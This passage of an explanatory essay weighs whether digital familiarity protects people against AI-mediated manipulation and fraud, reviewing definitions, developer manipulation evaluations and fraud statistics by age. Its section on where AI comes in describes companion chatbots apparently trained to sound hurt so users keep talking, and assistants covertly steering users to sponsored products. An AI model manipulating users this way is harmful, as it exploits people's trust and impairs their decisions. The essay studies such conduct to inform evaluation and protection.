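# Digital familiarity and vulnerability to AI-mediated manipulation

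## What the question is and what the terms mean

AI-mediated manipulation is influence by an AI system, or by someone using one, that bypasses or impairs a person's reasoning. For example, a chatbot might play on a lonely user's feelings to keep the conversation going, or a fraudster might use a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to write letters to victims. It is still unclear who is most at risk, and whether people who know digital technology well are any safer than others.

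In the April 2025 survey behind Pew Research Center's *Online Scams and Attacks in America Today*, about a quarter of American adults under 30 said they had at some time lost money to an online scam or attack, compared with 15% of those over 65. Several other fraud datasets show a similar pattern. Yet 84% of adults in the Pew survey called people aged 65 and over extremely or very likely to fall for an online scam, a view that young and old respondents shared, while only 22% said the same of adults aged 30 and under.

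One hypothesis is that familiarity protects people against manipulation. Someone who has received several hundred phishing emails, which pose as a bank or an employer to extract a password, has had the chance to learn what they look like. Someone who uses a chatbot every day has probably seen it flatter, make things up and drop a correct answer when the user objects. That experience should make people harder to fool. If so, old people are at risk mainly because many of them are newcomers, and teaching would help. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence on AI risks, mentions AI literacy as a proposed protection against manipulation and describes the evidence for it as limited. AI literacy here means understanding what AI systems do and how they fail, which is different from using them often.

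The rival hypothesis is that digital familiarity puts people at greater risk of manipulation. Manipulators use marketplaces, messaging apps, dating sites and trading platforms because that is where people are, so a person who shops, banks and dates online will encounter them more often than someone who doesn't. Being comfortable with technology may also make people careless.

Both hypotheses could be true of the same person, because the first is mostly about how likely a given attempt is to succeed and the second is mostly about how many attempts the person encounters. "Digital familiarity" is a loose term that covers time spent online, technical skill, knowledge of scams and experience with AI. A person can have some of these without the others. For example, a retired engineer may have plenty of skill but spend only an hour a week online, and a student who is online all day may know nothing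 about how investment fraud works. Age is a rough proxy for any of these four things.

### Persuasion, manipulation, deception and coercion

Suppose a woman is deciding whether to move her savings from one fund to another. An adviser who explains the fees and risks of both funds and leaves her to compare them is using rational persuasion. If he answers every question about fees by asking whether she really cares about her grandchildren, he is manipulating her. He may say nothing false, but the guilt keeps her from comparing the funds. If he invents the new fund's past returns, he is deceiving her. If he threatens to tell her family about an old debt unless she signs, he is coercing her.

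These cases differ in which part of the decision the influencer acts on. In *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), a paper about AI systems that influence one another, persuasion supplies information, arguments or framings that the target takes into its reasoning, deception corrupts the factual premises, and coercion changes the incentives by threatening and imposing penalties. Manipulation in the narrower sense acts on the reasoning itself. The philosopher Joseph Raz, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), held that coercion interferes with a person's options, whereas manipulation leaves the options alone and perverts the way the person chooses among them.

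El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, wrote a definition for AI output in particular. Manipulative output, on their account, has three features:

- The way it is put to users will probably win them over, so that they form, firm up or alter a belief, a preference or a habit of action.
- It works by exploiting cognitive biases and heuristics (the shortcuts people use to decide quickly) or by misrepresenting information.
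- It is likely to subvert or degrade the autonomy, quality or integrity of their decision-making.

Rationally persuasive output also has the first feature, but it convinces people with relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. "Persuasion" without an adjective covers both.

El-Sayed and colleagues treat deception, the instilling of false beliefs, as a special case of manipulation. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) cites philosophers who take this view and others who hold that manipulation is a special case of deception. The example of the adviser who harps on the grandchildren is a reason to prefer the first view, since he can succeed without instilling any false beliefs.

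According to *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023), scholars broadly agree that a deceiver must intend someone to believe what the deceiver takes to be false. It is doubtful whether a language model intends anything. El-Sayed and colleagues avoid this problem by considering an output's likely effect on its reader. The broad sense of manipulation, influence that bypasses or impairs reasoning, also does not require the machine to intend anything.

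Philosophers have not agreed on a definition of manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy groups most of their proposals into three kinds, which treat manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, as trickery, or as pressure that falls short of coercion. Each kind faces counterexamples. One influential account requires the influence to be hidden, and *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a paper on manipulative tactics in language models, also emphasizes covertness. But a teenager who nags for a new phone hides nothing, and most people would call persistent nagging manipulative. It is not obviously trickery either. Defining manipulation as pressure covers nagging but has trouble with gaslighting, in which the manipulator gets someone to doubt her own judgement. Some philosophers have concluded that no set of conditions picks out every case of manipulation and that there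 are only clearer and less clear cases.

This disagreement matters in practice because people who test AI systems have to count instances of manipulation. They can't identify manipulation by emotional appeal alone, because a graphic warning about smoking appeals to fear and few people would object to it. Real conversations also mix manipulation with legitimate persuasion. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of a fitness coach who cites the proven health benefits of exercise and shames the client's body in the same session. Any count of manipulative remarks therefore depends partly on somebody's judgement about which remarks qualify.

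Under most of these definitions, manipulation may or may not leave the target worse off. It can do good, as when a friend uses guilt to stop someone from returning to an abusive partner. Honest argument can also do harm, as when someone persuades a parent to serve a nutritious meal and neither of them knows that the child is allergic to an ingredient. The European Union's AI Act bans manipulative techniques only where they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) chose not to follow this restriction in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, partly because no ethical experiment can inflict significant harm on its participants.

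### Where the AI comes in

Sometimes the manipulator is the chatbot itself. A developer may train a companion app, a chatbot that plays the part of a friend or lover, to keep users talking. The training then rewards whatever has that effect, which may include sounding hurt when the user says goodnight. This can happen without anyone at the company intending it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* discusses such cases as unintended manipulation and names psychological dependence among the possible results. The manipulation can also be deliberate, since whoever deploys a chatbot can give it instructions that the user never sees.

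A criminal, by contrast, uses AI as a tool against people who may not know AI is involved. A language model can write a convincing message in any language that pretends to come from a bank, and a voice generator can imitate a relative who needs money at once. Manipulating people into handing over money or information is an old practice that security specialists call social engineering. AI makes it cheaper and removes the spelling mistakes that used to give many of these messages away.

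A company can also have its assistant promote products covertly. According to the same report, many companies have begun to place sponsored content in AI conversations or to use AI sales agents. Users can at least scrutinize a labeled advertisement, and philosophers disagree about how much ordinary advertising manipulates people. It is more troubling when a user asks an assistant for the best hearing aid and it recommends, in the tone of a neutral adviser, the one whose maker has paid. Even if every sentence about the hearing aid is true, the user is misled into believing that the advice is impartial.

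Familiarity relates differently to each of these three forms of manipulation. A chatbot can only steer people who talk to it, so users of companions and shopping assistants are, almost by definition, more exposed than non-users. But a scammer with a cloned voice can call someone who has only a landline. The knowledge that helps people protect themselves also differs. For example, knowing that a bank never asks for a password by email doesn't help someone resist a flattering companion. The puzzle about age comes from fraud statistics, which mostly do not separate scams that used AI from scams that did not. Because these statistics cover only crimes, they are weak evidence about the other two forms.

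### How developers test for it

A persuasion evaluation tests how much an AI system changes people's beliefs or actions, or how often it tries to do so by manipulative means. In a common design, participants rate their agreement with a statement, read something the model wrote or have a conversation with it, and then rate the statement again. A control group goes through the same steps without the model, because some people change their answer just because they are asked twice. The difference between the groups is the estimate of the model's effect. Some evaluations add a decision that involves money, because participants have nothing at stake when they only rate a statement.

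Developers have a practical reason to do this before release, because a fault is much harder to undo once millions of people use a model or anyone can download it. Some have also committed to it. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google assesses a new frontier model for dangerous capabilities before its first external deployment. One of the framework's thresholds concerns a model that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts", enough that severe additional harm can reasonably be expected. Google calls this threshold exploratory and describes research on the subject as nascent. Google added the category in September 2025, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), and a representative said then that its new tests included human participants.

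Makers of the most advanced AI models can follow a voluntary European Union code to comply with the AI Act. Signatories to the code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, published by the European Commission, commit to a full risk assessment at least before they place a model on the market. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, harmful manipulation is one of four risks they must always consider. The code's definition, reproduced in the European Partnership for Democracy's *Democracy and Electoral Processes GPAI comment* (2025), concerns the strategic distortion of behaviour or beliefs by targeting "large populations or high-stakes decision-makers". A large population includes people of every age and skill level, so it matters whom a developer tests.

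Akbulut and colleagues, who ran such an evaluation for Google DeepMind, distinguish efficacy from propensity. Efficacy is how often people change their beliefs or behaviour after talking to the model, compared with people who did not talk to it. Propensity is how often the model uses manipulative techniques, for instance the share of its replies that contain an appeal to guilt, a false promise or an invented deadline. The two have to be measured separately, because a model could appeal to guilt in every reply and convince nobody, or change many minds with plain facts. Akbulut and colleagues call their outcome measure "persuasive" efficacy because a participant who adopts the model's view may have been persuaded by a good argument.

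An evaluator can count guilt trips in a transcript without knowing much about the user, although a model may well talk differently to different people. Efficacy, however, depends on the person being manipulated. Evaluators often recruit through a crowd-working platform, a website where people register to do small paid tasks such as labelling pictures or filling in questionnaires. The registered workers are the participant pool, the people from whom the study recruits, and the researcher can set conditions such as country of residence. Everyone in that pool has a device, an account and some ease with online forms. Pew Research Center instead draws home addresses at random for its surveys and interviews some people by telephone, which gives nearly every adult in the United States a chance of selection.

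Some researchers use simulated participants instead of people. A simulated participant is a language model instructed to answer or converse as a person of a given description, such as a 78-year-old widower who reads the news on a tablet and does little else online. The model under test then tries its arguments on the simulated participant. Thousands of these conversations cost little, and no one is harmed, which matters because a realistic experiment would involve defrauding someone like a pensioner. Akbulut and colleagues caution that the value of such tests is limited by how realistic the simulated users are.

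The puzzle about age matters for testing because an efficacy result describes the people who took part, who may not be the people at risk. If familiarity protects, practised internet users such as crowd-workers will resist a model better than the general public would, and a developer who tests only on them will underestimate the danger to everyone else. If familiarity gives little protection and brings many more encounters, crowd-workers may be quite similar to the people who most need protecting. The test would then miss differences in exposure, because it gives each participant the same small number of encounters with a persuader, usually one, while outside the laboratory some people meet a persuader every day and others hardly ever do.

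## How familiarity can lower the risk per contact and raise the total risk

The money a person can expect to lose to manipulation in a year is the product of three numbers:

expected loss = attempts that reach the person × probability that an attempt succeeds × loss per success

These are the person's exposure, susceptibility and harm, in that order. An email that a spam filter deletes doesn't add to exposure because it never reaches anyone. Harm need not be financial, but most studies count financial losses.

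Researchers need different data for each number. They usually estimate exposure by asking people how often someone has tried to cheat them. The answers leave out attempts that people did not recognize, so a person who is bad at spotting scams may seem to meet few of them. The best way to measure susceptibility is to give everyone the same attempts, as when an employer sends all its staff a fake phishing email and counts who clicks. Dividing the number of victims in a survey by the number of people who reported an attempt gives a rougher estimate. Figures for loss per success come from bank records, complaints to the authorities and victims' own reports.

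Suppose a heavy internet user encounters ten times as many scams as a light user but is much harder to fool. Suppose also that the light user has more savings and loses more when a scam works.

| Invented figures for one year | Heavy user | Light user |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that reach the person | 200 | 20 |
| Probability that an attempt succeeds | 0.5% | 2% |
| Expected successes | 1.0 | 0.4 |
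| Loss per success | $200 | $1,600 |
| Expected loss | $200 | $640 |

Whether the light user or the heavy user is more vulnerable depends on the measure. If both saw the same messages, the light user would fall for four times as many. But the heavy user can expect to be scammed two and a half times as often in a year, while the light user can expect to lose about three times as much money. Familiarity reduces the number of successful scams only if it cuts the success rate by a larger factor than it increases the number of attempts. Here it cuts the success rate to a quarter but increases the number of attempts tenfold.

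Surveys often ask only whether someone lost money at least once. If attempts succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63% for the heavy user and 33% for the light user. These percentages understate the gap between the two users, because a person who falls for three scams counts only once.

Multiplying group averages can also mislead. The two users meet an average of 110 attempts, with an average success rate of 1.25%, which suggests about 1.4 successes each. The true average is 0.7, because the user who meets most of the attempts is also better at resisting them. The same error can occur when exposure figures come from one study and susceptibility figures from another.

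The probability of success also changes over time. *It didn't feel right but I needed a job so desperately* (Chanenson, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) analyses 405 Reddit posts by people seeking help with scams and argues that susceptibility is a changing state rather than a fixed trait. Someone who has just lost a job may answer a fake recruiter they would have ignored a year earlier.

The BBB Institute, an American consumer-education foundation, already uses a similar formula to rank types of scam from reports that the public submits. Its *2025 BBB Scam Tracker Risk Report* (2026) multiplies a scam type's share of all reports by the share of those reports that include a loss, and then by the type's median loss relative to the median for all scams. Online purchase scams made up 28.4% of reports in 2025, and investment and cryptocurrency scams only 1.4%. Most people who reported either kind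 had lost money. But the median loss was $68 for online purchases and $5,000 for investments, so investment scams had about three times the risk score.

The institute cautions that its "exposure" is a share of reports, which may not match how often scams reach people. Its "susceptibility", the share of reports that include a loss, has a similar weakness. It was nearly 40%, but few people report a phishing email they deleted, so the success rate per attempt must be far lower. The measure is also unstable by age, with people aged 65 and over having the lowest susceptibility in 2024 and the highest in 2025.

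### Routine activity theory

In 1979 the criminologists Lawrence Cohen and Marcus Felson proposed routine activity theory, which explains crime by the pattern of everyday life. They argued that a crime of direct contact happens when a motivated offender meets a suitable target and no capable guardian is present. A house full of electronics is a suitable target, and a neighbour at the window is a capable guardian. Cohen and Felson took the supply of offenders as given, so researchers who use the theory mostly study victims' habits.

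Online habits such as shopping and messaging mostly affect exposure, while guardians, which may be software or people, can affect any of the three numbers. A spam filter reduces exposure, a daughter who says "hang up" makes the attempt fail, and a bank that freezes the second transfer limits the loss.

*Routine Online Activity and Internet Fraud Targeting* (Pratt, Holtfreter and Reisig, 2010) applied the theory to a survey of 922 adults in Florida. Younger and better-educated people were more likely to report that a fraudster had approached them online, but age and education made no further difference once the analysis accounted for hours spent online and buying from websites. People who bought from websites had nearly four times the odds of being approached. The data are from 2004 and 2005, and only about 3% of the sample, roughly 30 people, reported an online approach. The data also don't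 show whether the approaches worked.

*Examining older adults' vulnerability to online health scams* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2025) covers both stages among 471 Chinese retirees. Those who used social media more, or more often clicked on unfamiliar links and downloaded unknown files, reported seeing more fraudulent health products. Contact with advertising, including television shopping and marketing calls, was by far the strongest predictor. Online shopping made no clear difference, unlike in Florida.

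Retirees' losses rose more steeply with exposure to the fraud if they had weak technical protection, and less steeply if younger relatives talked to them about scams. Rules imposed by relatives made no detectable difference. These findings come from a single survey of the relatives of students and staff at one university, so they cannot establish causes. The survey's measure of exposure also relied on people recognizing false medical claims when they saw them.

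*Risk factors for fraud victimization* (Koning, Junger and Veldkamp, 2024) provides the clearest sign that different parts of digital familiarity can have opposite effects on fraud risk. It modelled exposure, susceptibility and overall victimization separately, using a representative Dutch sample. Frequent internet users were at greater risk of fraud, but knowledge of fraud looked like a promising protection because it reduced susceptibility to the attempts people encountered.

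Whether an attempt succeeds depends partly on factors that have little to do with familiarity. *COVID‐19 frauds* (Kennedy, Rorie and Benson, 2021) surveyed about 2,200 American adults in the first summer of the pandemic. Daily routines predicted whether people felt that fraudsters had targeted them, but low self-control was the stronger predictor of becoming a victim.

*A Systematic Literature Review of Routine Activity Theory's Applicability in Cybercrimes* (2022) reports mixed results for the theory as a whole, which may be partly because measures of exposure are crude. *Routine citizen Internet practices and cyber victimization*, a 2022 study of 1,206 households in Virginia, found that time online was a poor indicator of contact with offenders and that particular activities better predicted particular crimes. Some exposure also happens offline. In *The Effects of Risky Behaviors and Social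 Factors*, a study of older fraud victims, those who opened marketing mail and answered unknown calls had been victims more often. A real person who is seldom online may therefore encounter many more scams than the light user in the example.

### The parts of digital familiarity

Time online mainly raises exposure, and what a person does online matters more than the hours spent. *Cybercrime Victimization and Problematic Social Media Use* summarizes earlier research in which social media use, the number of accounts and interaction with other users were associated with victimization, while passive use may have been protective. Time online could also make people less susceptible by giving them practice, but only if they find out which messages were fake, such as a fraudulent charity appeal.

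Technical skill can help people reduce their exposure with filters and privacy settings, and can make some attacks fail. A stolen password is little use if the account also requires a code from the owner's phone. But none of this stops a person from willingly sending money to a fraudster. Skill can also increase exposure, since it takes some skill to open an account on a cryptocurrency exchange, where investment fraudsters look for victims.

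People who know about a scam should be less likely to fall for it, because they recognize the script. *Exposed to Scams* (DeLiema, Fletcher and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 1,408 people who had reported a scam to the Better Business Bureau. Of those who had already heard of the scam they reported, 9% lost money, compared with 34% of the others. Part of this gap may reflect differences between types of scam. Of people who reported a bogus tax demand, 3% lost money, compared with 47% of those who reported an online purchase scam. If tax scams are also better known, knowledge will look more protective than it is.

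*In their own words*, a study of victims and near victims, found that more than two thirds of the near victims detected the fraud through what they knew about fraud, though people who escape may overestimate afterwards how much their knowledge helped. The study also distinguishes knowledge of fraud from expertise in a field, and cites earlier research in which victims of investment fraud knew more about finance than non-victims.

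"Experience with AI" covers at least three things. One is using AI, which raises exposure to manipulation by chatbots but not to scammers with cloned voices. It might make a scammer's call less likely to succeed, if the person asks a chatbot whether the caller's story sounds plausible.

AI literacy could make each attempt at manipulation less likely to succeed. A person who knows that software can copy a voice may hang up on a caller who sounds like their grandson and ring him back on his usual number. Someone who knows that a company can give its assistant hidden instructions may doubt the assistant's product advice. But people may not use this knowledge in the middle of a conversation.

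When the AI is the manipulator, trust in it raises the risk per contact, because a trusting user is more likely to accept a bad recommendation and may also lose more by acting on it without checking. But trust does not necessarily grow with use, since someone who has caught many of a chatbot's errors may rely on it less than a newcomer does.

Confidence in one's own judgement could help or hurt. Many of the near victims in *In their own words* were confident and decided quickly, which left the fraudster little time. But people who overrate their judgement may keep talking to a fraudster and see no reason to ask anyone else. In DeLiema and colleagues' survey, people who engaged with a scammer were more likely to lose money if they discussed the offer with nobody. Misplaced confidence could therefore raise both the chance that a fraud succeeds and the size of the loss.

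### Two arguments from age

Fraud figures by age have led people to a simple argument:

1. Young people are more familiar with digital technology than old people.
2. Young people lose money to fraud more often.
3. So familiarity does not protect people.

Even if both premises are true, the conclusion does not follow. The heavy user in the example suffers two and a half times as many frauds as the light user despite being four times harder to fool. How often people lose money depends on both exposure and susceptibility, so high exposure alone can produce a high rate of fraud.

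Young people as a group spend more time online, but they don't necessarily know more about scams. They also differ from old people in work, savings and living arrangements, any of which could affect their risk of fraud. A fair test of the effect of digital familiarity would compare people of the same age who have different amounts of it.

Statistical adjustment can partly account for differences in exposure. *Consumer Fraud against Older Adults in Digital Society* draws on a survey of 26,225 people. With internet use and online shopping held constant, people aged 18 to 34 had lower odds of experiencing identity theft and monetary fraud than those over 65, and about the same odds of experiencing buying scams. For all three types of fraud, people who never shopped online had less than half the odds of monthly shoppers. Online habits therefore account for much of the risk, and youth itself does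 not seem to add much. The adjustment is incomplete, though, because two people who shop online every month may still encounter very different numbers of scams.

Some studies define "victim" in a way that makes the popular argument look stronger. Parti (2023), in *What is a capable guardian to older fraud victims?*, surveyed 2,589 American adults and found that victims reported more familiarity with computers than non-victims of the same age group. Parti suggests overconfidence as a possible reason. However, several of the survey's questions counted people as victims even if a scammer had only contacted them, for instance with an email asking them to "verify" personal information. The paper mentions a further screening question about financial loss, but Parti classified people by their answers to the scam questions. People who use computers more get more of these emails, which could explain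 the result without overconfidence. Victims also had more protective tools, such as webcam covers, and some had installed them because of an earlier scam.

It is just as hard to show from crime figures that familiarity protects people. *Estimating the Social Cost of Corporate Data Breaches* (2026) compares how thieves obtained identity-theft victims' information. The method was digital in 45% of cases among people aged 16 to 29 and in 63% among those 65 and over. The paper takes this as a sign that growing up with the internet gives some resilience, and suggests that older people have fewer thefts overall because they have a smaller digital footprint. The resilience may be real, but these percentages can't establish it, because young people would also have a lower digital share if they lost their wallets more often.

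Old people lose more per fraud, but this doesn't show that they are more gullible. Loss per fraud includes only people who fell for one, and doesn't measure how many attempts they turned away. It also depends on wealth, since a student with $300 in the bank cannot lose $1,600, however trusting he is. Even if the light user in the example were exactly as hard to fool as the heavy user, each successful scam would still cost her eight times as much.

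Median losses also vary by type of scam, from $68 for online purchase scams to $5,000 for investment scams, so two age groups could differ greatly in average loss just because they encounter different types.

Still, large losses are some evidence of susceptibility, because many frauds take the money in stages. One person told the BBB Institute that they had deposited over $1,800 in five days for a fake job reviewing products, where some reviews required a payment. A victim who recognizes such a fraud on the first day loses less than one who recognizes it on the fifth. If researchers counted every request for money as a separate attempt, part of what now looks like harm would count as susceptibility. They would also need to know how many requests people of each age refused, but complaint records omit most refusals.

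## What fraud records and surveys show about age

Figures on fraud by age come from complaints to government agencies and consumer organizations, and from surveys in which pollsters ask a sample of the public whether anyone has cheated them. In most of these sources, younger people lose money more often and older people lose more each time. The difference in the size of losses is well established, but the difference in frequency is harder to establish because the sources cover different people and use different questions.

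### Complaints to the authorities

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main consumer protection agency in the United States, collects fraud reports in a database called the Consumer Sentinel Network. People file them with the FTC, other agencies or private bodies such as the Better Business Bureau. Nobody verifies the reports, and many come from people who saw through a scam and want to warn others. The FTC's *Consumer Sentinel Network Data Book 2024* (2025) covers 2.6 million fraud reports, 38% of which included a loss. Only 45% of the reports included a usable age, and the figures below come from those.

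| Age | Share of reports with a loss, 2024 | Median loss |
|---|---|---|
| 19 and under | 51% | $189 |
| 20–29 | 44% | $417 |
| 30–39 | 40% | $450 |
| 40–49 | 38% | $500 |
| 50–59 | 35% | $520 |
| 60–69 | 29% | $691 |
| 70–79 | 24% | $1,000 |
| 80 and over | 21% | $1,650 |

The 51% is a share of reports, not of people, so comparing the first and last rows doesn't show that younger people are more likely to lose money, although the consumer site Fraud.org read them that way in *Five Fraud Stats From 2025* (2026). People aged 80 and over filed about 51,700 reports, and roughly 10,900 of those mentioned a loss. If they had reported only 10,400 failed attempts instead of about 40,900, their share would also have been 51%, with the same number of victims.

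The share of reports that mention a loss also depends on the type of fraud. In 2024, 76% of reports about online shopping mentioned a loss, compared with 22% of reports about imposters, who pose as a bank, an official or a relative. Shoppers often discover the fraud when the parcel fails to arrive, after they have paid. Someone who hangs up on a fake Medicare official can report the call without losing anything. According to the FTC's *Protecting Older Consumers 2024–2025* (2025), phone scams of this kind made up the largest share of the no-loss reports from people aged 60 and over, while younger adults were much more likely to report losing money on online shopping.

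The FTC partly addresses this problem by dividing the number of reports by each age group's population. On that measure, people aged 60 and over still reported losses less often than people aged 18 to 59, and they filed far more no-loss reports. The FTC suggests that older people may be better at avoiding a loss when they encounter a scam, or more willing to report a scam that failed. Greater willingness to report failed scams could explain the extra no-loss reports, but not the lower rate of loss reports. Older people would also have to resist scams better, encounter fewer of the costly ones, or leave more of their losses unreported.

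Some evidence suggests that the trouble of reporting fraud discourages older people. The FTC cites a study by the economists Grosz and Raval, which found that reports rose after the agency made its reporting website easier to use, with the largest rise among older adults. Either the old site had discouraged older people from reporting, or more of them had been leaving out their age. Either way, the earlier figures undercounted them.

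Reports filed by relatives may also skew the record toward large losses. Someone else filed about 16% of the reports for people aged 80 and over, a far higher share than for any other age group. The median loss in those reports was $6,000. A son who finds a large transfer on his mother's bank statement may well report it, but he may never hear about the $40 she lost to a fake charity.

The share of fraud reports that involve a loss also changes a lot from year to year. According to the FTC, it rose from 27% in 2023 to 38% in 2024, while the number of reports stayed about the same. It seems unlikely that Americans became so much easier to cheat in one year, so part of the rise may reflect a change in who reports and which frauds they report. In the Better Business Bureau's figures for 2025, people aged 18 to 34 had the lowest share of reports with a loss of any age group, which contradicts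 the usual age pattern (BBB, 2026).

Reported losses to fraud reached about $16 billion in 2025, the highest on record (FTC, 2026). *New FBI Report* (2026), from AARP, the American association for people over 50, gives a rough breakdown by age. People aged 50 and over reported losing $4.3 billion and younger adults $2.3 billion. The two figures don't add up to the total, presumably because many people gave no age. But in at least one state, Illinois, the share of reports that involved a loss fell with age. Shimpi's *Younger Illinoisans get scammed more often*, a chart of FTC data on a personal website, shows that 41.5% of reports from residents aged 19 and under involved a loss, compared with 16% from those aged 80 and over. The median losses were $129 and $1,500, respectively.

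### The FBI's figures

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) takes complaints about all kinds of online crime, including hacking and extortion. The *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts just over a million complaints and $20.9 billion in losses. About a fifth of the complaints include no age.

| Age | Complaints, 2025 | Reported losses | Average per complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20 | 31,254 | $67 million | $2,100 |
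| 20–29 | 112,069 | $563 million | $5,000 |
| 30–39 | 153,293 | $1.7 billion | $11,100 |
| 40–49 | 167,066 | $3.0 billion | $17,700 |
| 50–59 | 124,820 | $3.7 billion | $29,600 |
| 60 and over | 201,266 | $7.7 billion | $38,500 |

People aged 60 and over filed a fifth of all complaints, more than any other age group, and accounted for 37% of the losses. Their bracket spans three decades or more, while most of the others span one, so the higher count doesn't mean that a 70-year-old is more likely to complain than a 45-year-old. The steep rise in average loss with age is much harder to explain by bracket width.

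The $38,500 average is higher than a typical older victim's loss because a small share of very large losses pulls it up. About 6% of complainants aged 60 and over (12,444 people) lost more than $100,000. The FTC's data are similarly skewed. In 2024, losses above $100,000 made up 5% of older adults' loss reports but 68% of the money lost. Total losses reported by older adults rose from about $600 million in 2020 to $2.4 billion in 2024, mostly because reports of losses above $100,000 became more common. After adjusting for population, the FTC found that older adults were nearly twice as likely as younger adults to report losing that much.

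Wealth explains some of this, since older people tend to have more to lose, as AARP points out. The FBI's table also includes losses of money that didn't belong to the complainant. In business email compromise, a fraudster poses as a manager or supplier to divert a payment. This crime accounts for about a fifth of the losses among complainants in their forties, many of whom were presumably reporting money their employer had lost.

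A good test of whether older people are easier to exploit would compare losses as a share of savings, but neither the FTC nor the FBI publishes those figures. Their records show that older victims lose more money, but not how much of the difference is due to greater wealth and how much to staying longer in frauds that take money in stages.

### Different frauds at different ages

The age gap varies widely by type of fraud, which overall rates don't show. After adjusting for population, the FTC found that people aged 60 and over were five times as likely as younger adults to report losing money to a tech support scam in 2024. They were nearly three times as likely to report a loss to a prize or lottery scam, 39% more likely for a romance scam, and 36% more likely for a scam by someone posing as a government official. They were much less likely to report losses to job and investment scams,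 even though they lost more money to investment scams than to any other kind.

*How Teens and Young Adults are Victimized*, an article from FedPayments Improvement, a Federal Reserve programme, cites an FTC finding that people aged 18 to 29 were three times as likely as other adults to report losing money to a rental or housing scam. The article attributes this to inexperience with landlords and leases, and to the search for cheap housing. Someone looking for a first flat may be skilled with a phone and still miss a warning sign that an experienced renter would recognise, such as a landlord who refuses to show the flat.

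Tech support scams provide the best evidence in these records that digital familiarity protects people. Typically, the user sees a full-screen warning that the computer has a virus, with a phone number for "Microsoft". Someone who knows that a web page can display any message will probably close the window. The fivefold gap between age groups fits that explanation. But scammers may also aim these warnings at older people, and the FTC's figures don't show how many people of each age saw one.

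The way scammers make contact also differs by age. Among people aged 60 and over as a whole, scams that began on social media produced the most loss reports and the largest total losses. Among those aged 80 and over, phone scams led both measures by a wide margin. The median loss for older victims was also higher for phone scams, at $2,210 compared with $650 for scams that began on social media. Much of the fraud that reaches the oldest people therefore doesn't depend on their use of the internet.

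Financial losses miss much of the harm to young people. In sextortion, an offender obtains a sexual image of someone, or claims to have one, and threatens to publish it. The FBI received 22,061 sextortion complaints from people in their twenties and 11,316 from people under 20, but only 6,121 from those aged 60 and over. Those under 20 lost about $115 on average, which is a poor measure of what they went through. The threat itself is coercion rather than manipulation, but the offender has often deceived the victim first, for instance by posing as someone of the same age who wants a relationship.

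### What surveys add

A survey of a random sample avoids the biggest weakness of complaint records because it reaches victims who never filed a complaint. The FTC cites national surveys of mass-market fraud in which only 4.8% of victims had complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau. The median loss was $100 in the 2017 survey, compared with $497 in the Sentinel reports for 2024. The years and the types of fraud differ, but the gap suggests that people are more likely to report large losses.

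In an April 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 9,397 adults, 21% said they had lost money to an online scam or attack at some point, and people under 30 said so more often than people over 65. This is stronger evidence of a difference in risk than it may seem, because the question covers a person's whole life. Someone with a 1% chance of losing money each year has about a 5% chance of having lost some after five years and an 18% chance after twenty. If the yearly risk were the same at every age, older people should therefore report more losses.

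This conclusion is open to two objections. Older people may have forgotten small losses or be unwilling to admit them to an interviewer. Some have also spent little time online, so the lower figure for older people may only reflect low exposure.

AARP's survey for 2026 found the opposite pattern. In it, 38% of all adults had experienced fraud, compared with 41% of those aged 50 and over, so the figure for younger adults must be lower, probably around 35%. The AARP and Pew results probably differ because the surveys define fraud differently. An earlier AARP survey, which *Five Fraud Stats From 2025* summarizes, counted anyone whose money or sensitive information had been stolen and used fraudulently. That would include someone whose credit card a waiter copied in 1995. Older people have had more years in which to experience fraud, so a broad question about a whole lifetime tends to produce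 a higher figure for them, whereas Pew's question leaves out frauds that took place offline.

In a June 2026 poll by the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research, a partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC, people aged 60 and over were more likely than younger people to say they encountered scam attempts every day. This result is the hardest to reconcile with the idea that young people simply encounter more scams. If older people really receive more attempts and lose money less often, they must be resisting a larger share of those attempts. The large number of no-loss reports that older people file with the FTC is consistent with this.

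However, such answers count only the attempts that people noticed, and older people may be more suspicious of unknown callers. Ten recorded messages about a car warranty may also be less dangerous than one fake job offer. The AP-NORC result is therefore a good reason not to assume that young people have higher exposure overall, but it doesn't show how many dangerous attempts each group receives. Measuring that would take something like phone and email logs from people of different ages.

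Surveys by banks and security companies are weaker evidence. These companies gain from alarming results because they sell protection against fraud or want customers to take more care. They also often publish too little about their samples and questions for anyone to check the results. F-Secure, a Finnish security software company, reported in 2026 that young people became victims more often, but that victims aged 65 to 74 were the most likely to have lost money.

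The second half of that finding and the FTC's data could both be accurate, even though older people who filed reports with the FTC were the least likely to mention a loss. F-Secure's percentage is a share of victims, while the FTC's is a share of everyone who filed a report, including people who had hung up at once. If "victim" includes people who gave away a password or downloaded a harmful file, many young victims may have lost no money. Neither percentage measures the chance that a particular attempt will succeed.

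FedPayments Improvement cites another such survey, in which over 90% of people born between 1997 and 2012 said they could spot a fake request for personal information, but under 30% said they always checked whether a request was genuine. The article treats this as a sign of dangerous overconfidence. It may be, but few people of any age always check, and someone who can recognize a fake message at a glance doesn't need to. The figures would be more informative alongside older people's answers to the same questions and a record of who lost money.

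### Losses that nobody reports

Because so few victims report fraud, estimates of its total cost to older adults depend mostly on guesses about unreported cases. The FTC estimates that older adults lost between $10.1 billion and $81.5 billion in 2024, compared with $2.4 billion in reported losses. Both ends of this range come from the same data and differ only in an assumption about people who lost $10,000 or more.

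The reporting rates come from a study that matched customer records from nine FTC court cases with the complaints database. In cases where the average loss was under $1,000, 2% of the victims had complained. In cases with a higher average, 6.7% had. For the high estimate, the FTC applied these rates to everyone:

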